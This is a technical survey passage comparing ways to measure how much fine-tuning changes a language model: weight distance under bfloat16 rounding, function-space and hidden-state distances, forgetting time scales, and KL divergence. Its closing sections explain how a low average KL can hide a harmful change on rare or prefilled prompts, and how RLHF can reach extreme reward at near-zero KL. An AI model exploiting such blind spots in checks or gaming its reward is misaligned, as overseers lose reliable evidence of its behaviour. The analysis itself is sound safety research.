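Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.000061 apart. A weight stored as 0.010010 must move by more than half that gap, about 0.0000305, before it rounds to a different value. The gap grows with the weight, so the threshold stays between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the weight's size.

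Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL. A full-sized Adam step at that rate is a tenth of the threshold. The effect of repeated upward steps on a weight depends on whether the training software also keeps a "master" copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits.

| Steps | Float32 master copy | Bfloat16 copy of the master | Weight kept only in bfloat16 |
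|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010010 | 0.010010 | 0.010010 |
| 1 | 0.010013 | 0.010010 | 0.010010 |
| 10 | 0.010040 | 0.010010 | 0.010010 |
| 11 | 0.010043 | 0.010071 | 0.010010 |
| 100 | 0.010310 | 0.010315 | 0.010010 |

Without a master copy, rounding erases each small update and the weight never changes. A master copy lets these updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the weight. Losing them can ruin training. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a robot-control model that scored 0 percent without a master copy and 94 percent with one.

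Rounding is the main reason a single step leaves most bfloat16 weights unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that each update to a 30-billion-weight model changed more than 99.4 percent of the float32 weights but less than 1 percent of their bfloat16 copies.

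Rounding alone does not guarantee that a weight stays unchanged over a whole run. In an RL run with 560 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight could move 0.00056 if every update had the same sign. That is about 18 times the rounding threshold for a weight of size 0.01. If the signs were random, the weight would typically move only 0.000024, and roughly 80 percent of weights of that size would still round to their original values. SFT often uses a learning rate tens of times higher, so most weights would pass the threshold in either case.

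There is evidence that RL updates largely cancel. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine between them was 0.997 in SFT, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction, but −0.007 in RL, meaning their directions were almost unrelated. Noise, a low learning rate and rounding could therefore produce much of the sparsity without RL selecting a special set of weights.

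The same paper showed that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of learning. RL with plain SGD changed 0.02 to 0.46 percent of the weights, while RL with AdamW changed roughly 8 to 13 percent and reached similar accuracy. Under SGD, the few weights with large gradients can change enough to be counted, while the rest stay below the threshold.

### Does RL favor particular weights?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible, but argue that the shape of the pretrained model determines where the visible changes fall. In their account, each RL step changes the output probabilities only slightly, and the model's shape steers the update into directions of low curvature. Rounding hides the smallest changes elsewhere. They note that the training software keeps its optimizer state in float32, so the updates are not lost before they can add up.

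Two findings support the claim about rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training in float32 removed most of the sparsity without improving task performance.

One study of update geometry compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the model, when two runs were compared, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in at least one run changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changes tended to fall on weights close to zero and outside the "principal weights", which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix.

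Rounding could produce some of this pattern too. A smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, so the same small weights would tend to change in every run, while large principal weights would seem untouched. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that the updates from two RL runs on the same model were nearly perpendicular in every layer. The runs changed many of the same weights, but not by similar amounts or in the same directions. One would expect this if noise made up much of each update.

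Zhu and colleagues' spectral measures, which don't depend on counting, are stronger evidence. RL barely rotated the main directions of the weight matrices, whereas SFT rotated them substantially. One comparison used versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, but the SFT run's learning rate was 50 times that of the RL run, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

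### The Qwen3-14B disagreement

Published measurements of these two versions of Qwen3-14B also conflict. Zhu and colleagues found 68.3 percent of the weights unchanged after RL and 18.8 percent unchanged after SFT. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, studied what appear to be the same released models and reported that about 98 percent of the weights had changed in both. They concluded that the difference in behavior between RL and SFT comes from the training objective, not from how much of the model each changes.

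The disagreement depends on what counts as a change and which starting point is used. Nearly every weight would count as changed after RL if the files were compared in float32 without rounding. But precision can't explain the total changes that Bai and colleagues report, which are 29,134 for RL and 29,034 and 29,462 for two SFT models. With full-sized Adam steps, the SFT settings would let each weight move about 0.007 and the RL settings less than 0.0006, so the RL model should have ended up much closer to its starting point. The near-equal totals would make sense if the comparison used another version of Qwen3-14B, such as the instruction-tuned one, because the distance between that version and the true starting point would account for most of all three totals. In that case, we could learn almost nothing about RL from the 98 percent figure.

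The choice of tolerance adds a smaller discrepancy. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counted as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues required identical bfloat16 values. For DeepScaleR, an RL model with 1.5 billion weights, they found 53.8 percent of weights unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues found 77.4 percent with the fixed tolerance. The tolerance can miss changes only in weights below about 0.002, where bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart. In a model of the same family and size, Miahi and Belilovsky found that only 5 percent of weights were smaller than 0.0016. Most of the 24-point gap therefore probably has another cause, perhaps a difference in how the two groups converted the files.

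A count of changed weights is thus hard to interpret without the number format, the tolerance, the exact starting model and the learning rate. Norms are less sensitive to these details. Rounding away a change of 0.000003 barely affects a Euclidean distance, although billions of such changes can add up.

### What weight distance does well

Weight distance requires no prompts, and it also covers every weight, including those that affect only rare inputs. Two models with the same architecture and identical weights compute the same function on every possible input, which no finite set of test prompts could establish. If the weights differ, something has changed, even if both models give the same results on every behavioral test. This could happen when fine-tuning has altered only the response to one unusual phrase.

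Parameter distance also takes little compute to measure. The bfloat16 weights of a model with 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, and computing most of the norms requires reading two such files once. A developer can measure the distance in each layer after every training step, and can enforce a limit on it exactly by projection.

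## Function-space and representation distances

Function-space distance D directly measures how much fine-tuning has changed a model's outputs, which weight distance can't show. D is the root mean squared difference between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, and a developer can estimate it from a random sample of inputs.

In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) changes the output by 0.1x. On a sample of inputs 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, which gives D = 0.22. With inputs of 10, 20 and 30, the same change in weights gives D = 2.2.

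The spread of the squared differences also gives an error bar for D. If their standard deviation is about as large as their mean, 400 inputs determine D to within roughly 5 percent. This calculation can fail when changes are rare. If fine-tuning shifts the output by 10 on one input in a thousand and leaves the others unchanged, the true distance is 0.32, but a sample of 300 inputs has a 74 percent chance of missing every changed input. The estimate and its error bar are then both zero.

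### An early test on image classifiers

Benjamin and colleagues checked how well parameter distance tracks function-space distance. They trained a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. They measured the two distances between consecutive updates, between consecutive epochs, and from the initial weights.

The ratio of function-space distance to parameter distance fell during training and settled only when the test error leveled off, around epoch 60. A given movement of the weights therefore changed the outputs more early in training than later. For most of the run, epochs that moved the weights farther tended to change the outputs less, although both distances from the initial weights grew together.

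The network was also trained from three random starting points on 5,000 images. The weights started far apart and moved farther apart, while the outputs started nearly the same and at first followed almost the same path. All these networks learned from scratch. Fine-tuning starts after the ratio between weight distance and output distance has settled for the old task, and a new task might disturb it again, so the experiment doesn't show what the ratio would be during fine-tuning.

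A few hundred images were enough to estimate most of the distances to within a few percent, although distances between epochs required nearly 1,000. Benjamin and colleagues then used the function-space distance as a penalty against forgetting. They tested this on permuted MNIST, a series of handwritten-digit tasks that each scramble the pixels in a different fixed way. A network with two hidden layers learned eight of these tasks in turn. A memory held 1,024 old examples, divided equally among the earlier tasks, with the network's original outputs on them, and the penalty increased as the network's new outputs moved away from the stored ones.

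With plain Adam, the network almost completely forgot the first task. The function-space penalty preserved performance on that task better than retraining on the same 1,024 examples did. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to each weight according to the weight's estimated importance to old tasks. It did worse than Synaptic Intelligence, which computes importance from how much each weight helped lower the loss. Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own penalty but took the settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence from earlier publications, which weakens the evidence that their penalty works better than EWC.

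### Estimating the distance without stored data

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model may have none of the original training data. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the data with a few summary statistics.

The usual shortcut is to treat the outputs as linear in the weights, which works badly for large displacements. In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the output unchanged, but the linear formula predicts a change of 9x − 0.9x = 8.1x. Dhawan and colleagues instead compute the change layer by layer. The change in a layer's result is

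(change in weights) × (old input to the layer) + (new weights) × (change in that input)

In the example, the second layer's result changes by −0.9 · x + 0.1 · 9x = 0, which is correct. The only approximation so far is in the activation functions. For a ReLU network, the method assumes that each hidden unit is on for the same inputs as before.

To avoid storing data, the method records the mean and covariance of the inputs and the fraction of inputs that turn each unit on. It then draws artificial inputs from a Gaussian and turns each unit on at random with its recorded frequency. A second version passes the means and covariances through the layers instead of sampling.

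The method fails when fine-tuning switches units on or off. If a unit's weight goes from 1 to −1, an input of 1 now produces 0, but the approximation gives −1. The method also treats units as independent, although they often turn on together. Dhawan and colleagues tested the effect of these simplifications on Split CIFAR-100, a sequence of six image-classification tasks, by using each estimate as a penalty against forgetting. In this comparison, they measured output differences by KL divergence.

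| Inputs | On/off patterns | Average accuracy (%) | Change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Computed from each input | 78.3 | −0.7 |
| Stored images | Random | 73.3 | −5.0 |
| Gaussian samples | Computed from each input | 75.6 | −1.9 |
| Gaussian samples | Random | 72.4 | −8.2 |

The fully summarized version barely beat EWC, which scored 71.6 percent. Its score rose to 77.8 percent when it kept separate statistics for each class and used Euclidean distance to measure output differences.

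Summaries don't always save memory, because a covariance matrix grows with the square of the input size. For inputs of 3,000 numbers and tasks with ten classes, the version with Gaussian inputs needed 44 percent more memory than typical methods that store 200 examples. The derivation covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so extending the method to language models would require more than means and covariances.

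### Distances between hidden layers

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. Feature distance compares these instead of the outputs. If Φ(x; θ) stands for the activations on input x, it is

d = average over x of ‖Φ(x; θ) − Φ(x; θ₀)‖²

Activation size varies a lot between layers, so researchers often measure distance as one minus the cosine between the old and new hidden states, which depends only on direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that after RL, the cosine between corresponding hidden states was 0.987 at layer 1 but only 0.489 at layer 28. Some increase in distance with depth is expected, since each layer works on the altered results of the layers before it.

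Principal angles compare the directions along which two models' activations vary. One runs both models on the same inputs, subtracts each model's mean activation, and uses principal component analysis to find the k directions of greatest variance for each. These unit vectors form the columns of a matrix A for the pretrained model and B for the fine-tuned one. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces spanned by these columns, with the largest singular value corresponding to the smallest angle.

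Suppose the pretrained activations vary in a plane, and fine-tuning tilts that plane by 30 degrees around a line within it. That line stays fixed, so the principal angles between the original and tilted planes are 0 and 30 degrees, with cosines of 1 and 0.866. A principal angle of 90 degrees means that a direction in one subspace is perpendicular to the whole of the other.

Principal angles don't change when hidden states rotate within the subspace, so all of them can be zero even if every hidden state has moved. They are also sensitive to k, the number of directions included. If the last direction included and the first one left out have similar variance, a tiny change in the model can swap them and produce an angle of 90 degrees.

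### Rotations that leave the outputs unchanged

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (1, 2), giving 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn changes the hidden state to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the result is again 8 + 3 = 11. The cosine between the old and new hidden states is zero, so by that measure the representation has changed completely, but the output is the same.

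The same operation works on whole language models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the algebra for a block that computes W_out · σ(W_in · x), where σ is the activation function. The operation replaces x with Qx, W_in with W_in·Qᵀ and W_out with Q·W_out, where Q is any rotation. Since QᵀQ is the identity, W_in·Qᵀ·Qx equals W_in·x, so the input to σ is unchanged. The block's output is rotated by Q, as the next block requires, and the output layer then undoes the rotation.

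Most current models rescale the hidden state between blocks with an operation called RMSNorm. According to *QuaRot* (2024), the rotation symmetry still holds with RMSNorm because it divides by the length of the hidden state, which a rotation doesn't change. This requires first moving any separate scale factors in RMSNorm into the neighboring weights. An older operation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, which breaks the symmetry, but a model that uses LayerNorm can be rewritten in an equivalent form that has the symmetry.

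Adam can drift along these rotations, as it can along rescaling directions, but gradient descent with small steps doesn't. A rotation preserves the distances between pairs of hidden states, so a developer can check for a pure rotation by comparing those distances before and after fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a similar measure to distinguish representations that move together from ones that move relative to each other.

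The reverse case, in which outputs change but representations don't, is more restricted. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final output layer accounts for the difference. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves for two-layer linear networks that similar representations and similar functions can each occur without the other. But if a network is robust to noise in its weights, its representations have to reflect the task.

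### Feature distance as a penalty

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, compared a penalty on feature distance with L²-SP, the penalty on Euclidean distance from θ₀ that Li and colleagues proposed. They fine-tuned CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million captioned images, on each of nine image-classification tasks. To measure forgetting, they froze the fine-tuned network, trained a linear classifier on its final features for each of the other tasks, and compared the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained the same way on the original network's features.

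The table gives the change in that accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the fine-tuning tasks: EuroSAT (satellite images) and SVHN (house numbers).

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | No penalty | L²-SP | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Car models | −6.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| EuroSAT | CIFAR-100 | −6.0 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| EuroSAT | House numbers | −4.5 | −2.5 | +3.0 |
| SVHN | Car models | −15.3 | −2.0 | −2.9 |
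| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | −18.1 | −10.1 | −2.7 |

After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, accuracy fell on six of the eight other tasks under L²-SP and on none under the feature penalty. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 98.2 percent with both penalties, so the feature penalty did not protect the other tasks by reducing what the model learned about EuroSAT. The car models in the SVHN runs are an exception.

Mukhoti and colleagues computed the feature penalty only on images from the new task, so unlike Benjamin and colleagues they needed no old examples. Preserving only the last layer's features did not work well, so they combined activations from five points in the network. Their test of forgetting somewhat favors a feature penalty, because it uses a linear classifier, which can succeed only if the features remain useful. L²-SP also brought the features back toward their original values late in training, so the comparison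 doesn't fully separate the effects of weight distance and feature distance.

### Changes that the outputs do not show

According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two models can give the same answers on one task but differ in which task-irrelevant information they have discarded. A later task might need that information, and its loss can show in the hidden layers before it shows in any output.

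Representations can also change long before the results of a coarse behavioral test do. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with LoRA on conversations meant to make them more helpful or harmless. They tracked the hidden states of 750 prompts with persistent homology, which links points within a growing distance of each other and records when clusters and loops appear and disappear. Because this method uses only distances between points, rotating the hidden states doesn't change the result.

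Most of the reorganization happened early in fine-tuning. In the three models without prior instruction training, the share of harmful requests refused stayed around 2 to 3 percent throughout. But the next-token probabilities changed, and the hidden states changed fastest at the same time or only slightly earlier. The refusal rate was therefore too crude a measure to detect the change in the outputs.

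Hidden states can change a lot without harm. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that moved hidden states farther from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did, 1.28 times as far in one 7-billion-parameter model. On general knowledge questions, a model scored 57.4 percent before fine-tuning and 57.5 percent after. However, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that shifts in the internal directions for particular concepts correlated strongly with changes in behavior.

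### Two time scales of forgetting

If a model stops doing something, its outputs don't show whether the representations behind the old behavior are gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured changes in behavior and representations separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they controlled.

Each sentence in this language has 16 tokens. It starts as one root symbol, which expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, for four levels in total. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, and at every level each symbol has six possible expansions, or rules. The rules for one symbol are synonyms, like different phrases with the same meaning. No pair of symbols can come from two different parents, so every grammatical sentence has exactly one analysis.

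Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for each symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model with Adam on sentences from the reduced grammar. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the training sentences, but nothing in the training penalized them.

One study measured behavior by counting how often the model used a deleted rule in the sentences it generated. It measured representations by replacing one expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym and comparing the hidden states for the two versions. After pretraining, these hidden states are nearly identical because synonyms have the same implications for what comes next. If the model stops treating the deleted rule as a synonym, their similarity falls toward the level for two different symbols.

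The model quickly stopped using the deleted rules, whose share fell from one half to nearly zero at every level. The similarity stayed close to 1 until orders of magnitude more steps had passed. During that interval, the model could still predict the continuation of a context written in deleted rules almost as well as possible.

Suppression began at the lowest level of the grammar, and each higher level took about √3 (1.7) times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues explain this with a model that keeps the pretrained features fixed and retrains only the output layer. Its first gradient step is proportional to the change in token probabilities that the new grammar requires, and this change is smaller for higher-level rules. A linearization of the whole transformer around θ₀ matched the real timing only at the lowest level and was too slow at the others. The features must therefore adapt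 somewhat even at this early stage, and the scaling at higher levels remains unexplained.

### Why the time scales differ

Under Adam with learning rate η, a steady gradient moves a weight about ηt in t steps, and a noisy one moves it about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η with a steady gradient and to 1/η² with a noisy one.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates. Suppression followed the 1/η rule and the loss of representations followed the 1/η² rule, which gives these approximate times:

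| Learning rate | Steps until suppression | Steps until representations are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 3.3 times as many | 11 times as many |
| 0.0001 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.0003 | One third | One ninth |

Late in training, the distance from θ₀ also grew as η√t. The weights kept drifting long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules, and this drift eventually destroyed the representations. Two runs can therefore suppress a behavior equally but damage the representations by different amounts. For example, a run of 10,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate has the same ηt as a run of 1,000 steps, but noise moves the weights only about a third as far.

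Luo and colleagues found evidence that the representations of deleted rules disappear because of noise, rather than because training continues to push the rules down. They changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once its score was far enough below the top score. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

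Luo and colleagues also tried AdamW's weight decay with θ₀ in place of zero, which pulled the weights toward their pretrained values with strength λ. Suppression was as fast as before, since it needs only a small displacement, but the weights stopped drifting. With a strong enough pull, the representations of the deleted rules survived entire runs of up to 10 million steps. Ordinary weight decay moves the weights toward zero, and so away from θ₀, over about 1/(ηλ) steps. When that was shorter than the time the noise took to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner.

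### Relearning and a bilingual test

If the old representations remain, the old behavior should be quick to restore. Luo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on the full grammar, starting from various points in the run. When retraining started after suppression but before the representations were lost, the model relearned the deleted rules at the three upper levels much faster than a model trained from scratch learned them. When retraining started from the end of the run, only the root-level rules were still relearned faster. Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because the model had to undo a stronger suppression. These results come from a single run.

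Prompting was less effective than retraining at getting the model to use the deleted rules again. When given the first half of a sentence written partly in deleted rules, the model continued almost entirely in the rules it had kept, even though it could still interpret the deleted ones. A test that relies on prompts could therefore miss an ability that a little training would bring back.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They pretrained a model with 34 million weights on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped producing French. They also compared its hidden states on normal French sentences and on the same sentences with the words shuffled. If the two become more alike, the model is losing the ability to encode what a French sentence means.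 This similarity rose quickly only after about 100 steps.

Before step 1,000, retraining on both languages restored French almost immediately. From then on, it took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had seen only English. Fine-tuning an English–Turkish model only on English gave similar results, as did removing English instead. The 1/η and 1/η² rules were tested only on the artificial grammar. At the learning rate used here, even a short fine-tuning run could pass through both stages.

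There is less evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two coding models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, and saw a similar separation only in limited cases. In all these tests, fine-tuning narrowed what the model does without teaching it anything new. When the researchers instead replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the model had to relearn that level and the ones above it, and they could not tell from their measurements whether the old representations had disappeared.

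## KL divergence between output distributions

KL divergence measures how much fine-tuning has changed a model's output probabilities. It can detect a shift too small to change a refusal rate, but it doesn't measure changes in hidden states that leave the outputs unchanged. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) defined earlier is the forward KL, which averages log ratios over what the pretrained model would say. Reverse KL averages them over what the fine-tuned model would say. For a single next token y, it is

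KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Reverse KL is large when the fine-tuned model often produces outputs that the original model almost never produced. Forward KL is large when fine-tuning has nearly eliminated outputs that used to be common.

| Two tokens before fine-tuning | After | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

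If the probability of the second token in the first row fell to zero, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would be only 0.69. RL penalties normally use reverse KL because it can be estimated from the answers that training already samples from the current model.

### From tokens to whole answers

Since token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. This gives the chain rule for KL:

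KL for answers = Σ over positions of the average next-token KL, given the text so far

A prefix is the text so far. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write the rule as a sum over all possible prefixes, weighting each by its probability under the first model in the divergence. So forward KL averages over prefixes that the pretrained model would generate, and reverse KL averages over prefixes that the fine-tuned model would generate.

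If the KL divergence between two models averages 0.01 nats per token, it totals 5 nats over a 500-token answer. A KL of 0.01 nats is a small change at one position, such as a choice between two tokens going from 50–50 to 57–43. A total of 5 nats means that a typical answer from one model is about 150 times less probable under the other. The same total could also come from one token with a KL of 5 nats and 499 with none. A reported KL is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per answer. The per-answer figure also tends to grow when fine-tuning makes answers longer.

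### Estimating KL from samples

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so researchers estimate KL from samples. For reverse KL, they sample answers from the fine-tuned model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. For forward KL, they sample the answers from the pretrained model instead.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the second row of the table, sampling the first token gives log(0.50/0.99), or −0.68, and sampling the second gives 3.91. These average to the true reverse KL of 1.61, but a small sample can easily produce a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative.

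A common remedy, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each term. This correction averages zero and makes every term nonnegative, so the two values become 0.30 and 2.93. The remedy works badly when the fine-tuned model occasionally writes something that was far more probable before fine-tuning, because the ratio is then very large.

Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact next-token KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled answer. In the two-token example, this gives 1.61 every time. The method adds little computation because the models have already computed the necessary probabilities. Its variance is provably no higher than that of the plain estimate.

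They compared the methods on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. With one sample per prompt at a time, the plain method gave an average estimate of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The exact per-token method gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.11. Schulman's method gave an average of 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and they attribute the low average to numerical instability. The noise also affected training. Over five RL runs with each method, reward and KL varied widely with the plain estimate and much less with the exact per-token one.

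A better estimator reduces noise, but the result still depends on the choice of prompts. For example, *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts from earlier tasks rather than from the new task.

KL also weights each prefix by how often the model writes it. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" only 0.1 percent of the time, and fine-tuning keeps that probability the same but changes what follows "Sure" by 10 nats. This adds only 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 nats, to both forward and reverse KL. If a user can start the reply with "Sure", the divergence in what follows is the full 10 nats. Some researchers compute next-token KL along fixed text, such as stored web pages. That text can include prefixes that neither model would write, so the result is not the forward or reverse KL between their answers.

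### The Fisher matrix

For a small displacement Δ, KL depends on the weights in a simple way. It is zero when Δ is zero, and it can't be negative, so zero displacement is a minimum and the first derivatives vanish there. As Chen and colleagues show in their derivation, the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ

For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence averaged over prompts is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is the average of ggᵀ over prompts and the model's own answers, where g is the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights. Forward and reverse KL share this quadratic leading term, so they differ noticeably only for larger changes. Halving a small δ cuts both to about a quarter.

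Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean distance. Natural gradient descent instead multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which gives the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given small KL divergence. For a model with 7 billion weights, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical versions have to approximate it.

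Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only the diagonal of F. Its penalty is

(α/2) · Σ Fᵢ · Δᵢ²

where Fᵢ is the diagonal entry for weight i, and α again sets the strength. This is a Euclidean penalty with a separate price for each weight, and with α = 1 it estimates KL on the old task as if no two weights interacted.

The two-weight model y = a·b·x outputs "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). At weights (1, 1) and x = 1, all four entries of F are 0.197. The off-diagonal entries are as large as the diagonal ones because both weights act on the same output.

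| New weights (a, b) | Actual forward KL | Full Fisher estimate | Diagonal estimate (EWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.00097 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.0042 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The diagonal estimate is the same for the second and third rows, even though the two changes reinforce each other in one and nearly cancel in the other. In the last row, even the full-matrix estimate is inaccurate because the displacement is large enough for the Jacobian to change along it.

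The expansion can also fail while the Jacobian stays fixed. At x = 10, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99995. Changing a from 1 to −1 reverses the answer, and the actual KL is 10 nats, but the Fisher estimate is 0.009. When one answer has a probability near 1, a slight change in the logits barely affects the probabilities, so the relevant entries of F are close to zero. EWC therefore applies almost no penalty to changes in the weights that control the model's most confident answers.

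Dhawan and colleagues attribute the weak results of methods like EWC to the quadratic expansion, but their results on Split CIFAR-100, the sequence of image-classification tasks, suggest that it is only part of the problem. Linearizing the network's outputs is equivalent to the same expansion for small changes, yet penalizing KL on stored images with linearized outputs scored 77.6 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for EWC. Their layer-by-layer approximation scored only slightly higher, at 78.3 percent, though it forgot less than the linearized method (0.7 points instead of 2.0). Most of EWC's shortfall on this test probably comes from discarding the off-diagonal entries and the old images. Dhawan and colleagues also warn that many implementations compute gradients from the dataset's labels rather than from answers sampled from the model, which gives a different matrix with a weaker theoretical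 basis.

### What a small KL guarantees

KL limits how much a model's average score can change. If every answer receives a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, then

change in expected score ≤ √(KL / 2)

If answers are scored from 0 to 1, the average score changes most when every answer that became more probable after fine-tuning scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. The change then equals the total probability that moved between answers, called the total variation distance. This distance is at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. The bound holds for either direction of KL, and also for the average KL over a set of prompts if the scores come from the same prompts.

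Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a version of this bound with √(2·KL), which is twice as large. Their proof allows the score to change by twice the total variation distance, which is possible for a score between −1 and 1 but not for one between 0 and 1.

| KL per answer (nats) | Largest change in expected score (percentage points) | Bound in *TMS* (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
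| 0.0001 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | No limit | No limit |

The tighter bound is nearly exact for small changes. When a two-way choice shifts from 50–50 to 60–40, the forward KL is 0.0204 nats, the bound is 10.1 points, and the actual change is 10 points. For long answers, however, the guarantee is hard to obtain. Limiting the change to 5 points over 500 tokens requires an average KL of 0.00001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound no longer limits the change.

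Chen and colleagues start from a seemingly stronger bound, which says that for small updates the old task's loss rises at most in proportion to KL. This can hold only where the gradient of that loss is zero, as at a minimum. Elsewhere, the loss changes in proportion to the size of the update and KL in proportion to its square, so a small enough update can violate the bound.

### One prompt in a thousand

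The guarantee covers an average, so it allows severe changes on a few prompts. For example, the probability of a harmful response could rise from 0.001 to 0.5 on one prompt in a thousand, with the probabilities of all other responses to that prompt shrinking in proportion, while the model's output distribution stays the same on the remaining prompts.

| | On the affected prompt | Averaged over all prompts |
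|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.0007 |
| Reverse KL | 2.76 | 0.0028 |
| Probability of the harmful response | +0.499 | +0.0005 |

An average forward KL of 0.0007 limits the change in any average score to about 1.9 points. That limit holds here, even though the model now gives a harmful answer half the time on the affected prompt. A model in which every 50–50 choice had moved to about 52–48 could have the same average KL, so the average does not distinguish the two models.

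More generally, if a group of prompts makes up a share s of the total, its average KL can be as high as the overall average divided by s. With an overall average of 0.0028 nats, a group that makes up one prompt in a million could have an average KL of 2,800 nats. As with function-space distance, a random sample may also miss every affected prompt and give an estimate of exactly zero. If the affected prompts contain a phrase that never occurs in the test distribution, a sample of any size will miss them. A low average KL therefore doesn't rule out a severe change on rare or untested inputs.

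### Extreme rewards at low KL

Rare answers can cause a similar problem even on a single prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on human judgments scores the answers, and a KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail when rewards under the pretrained model are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while its reverse KL is arbitrarily close to zero.

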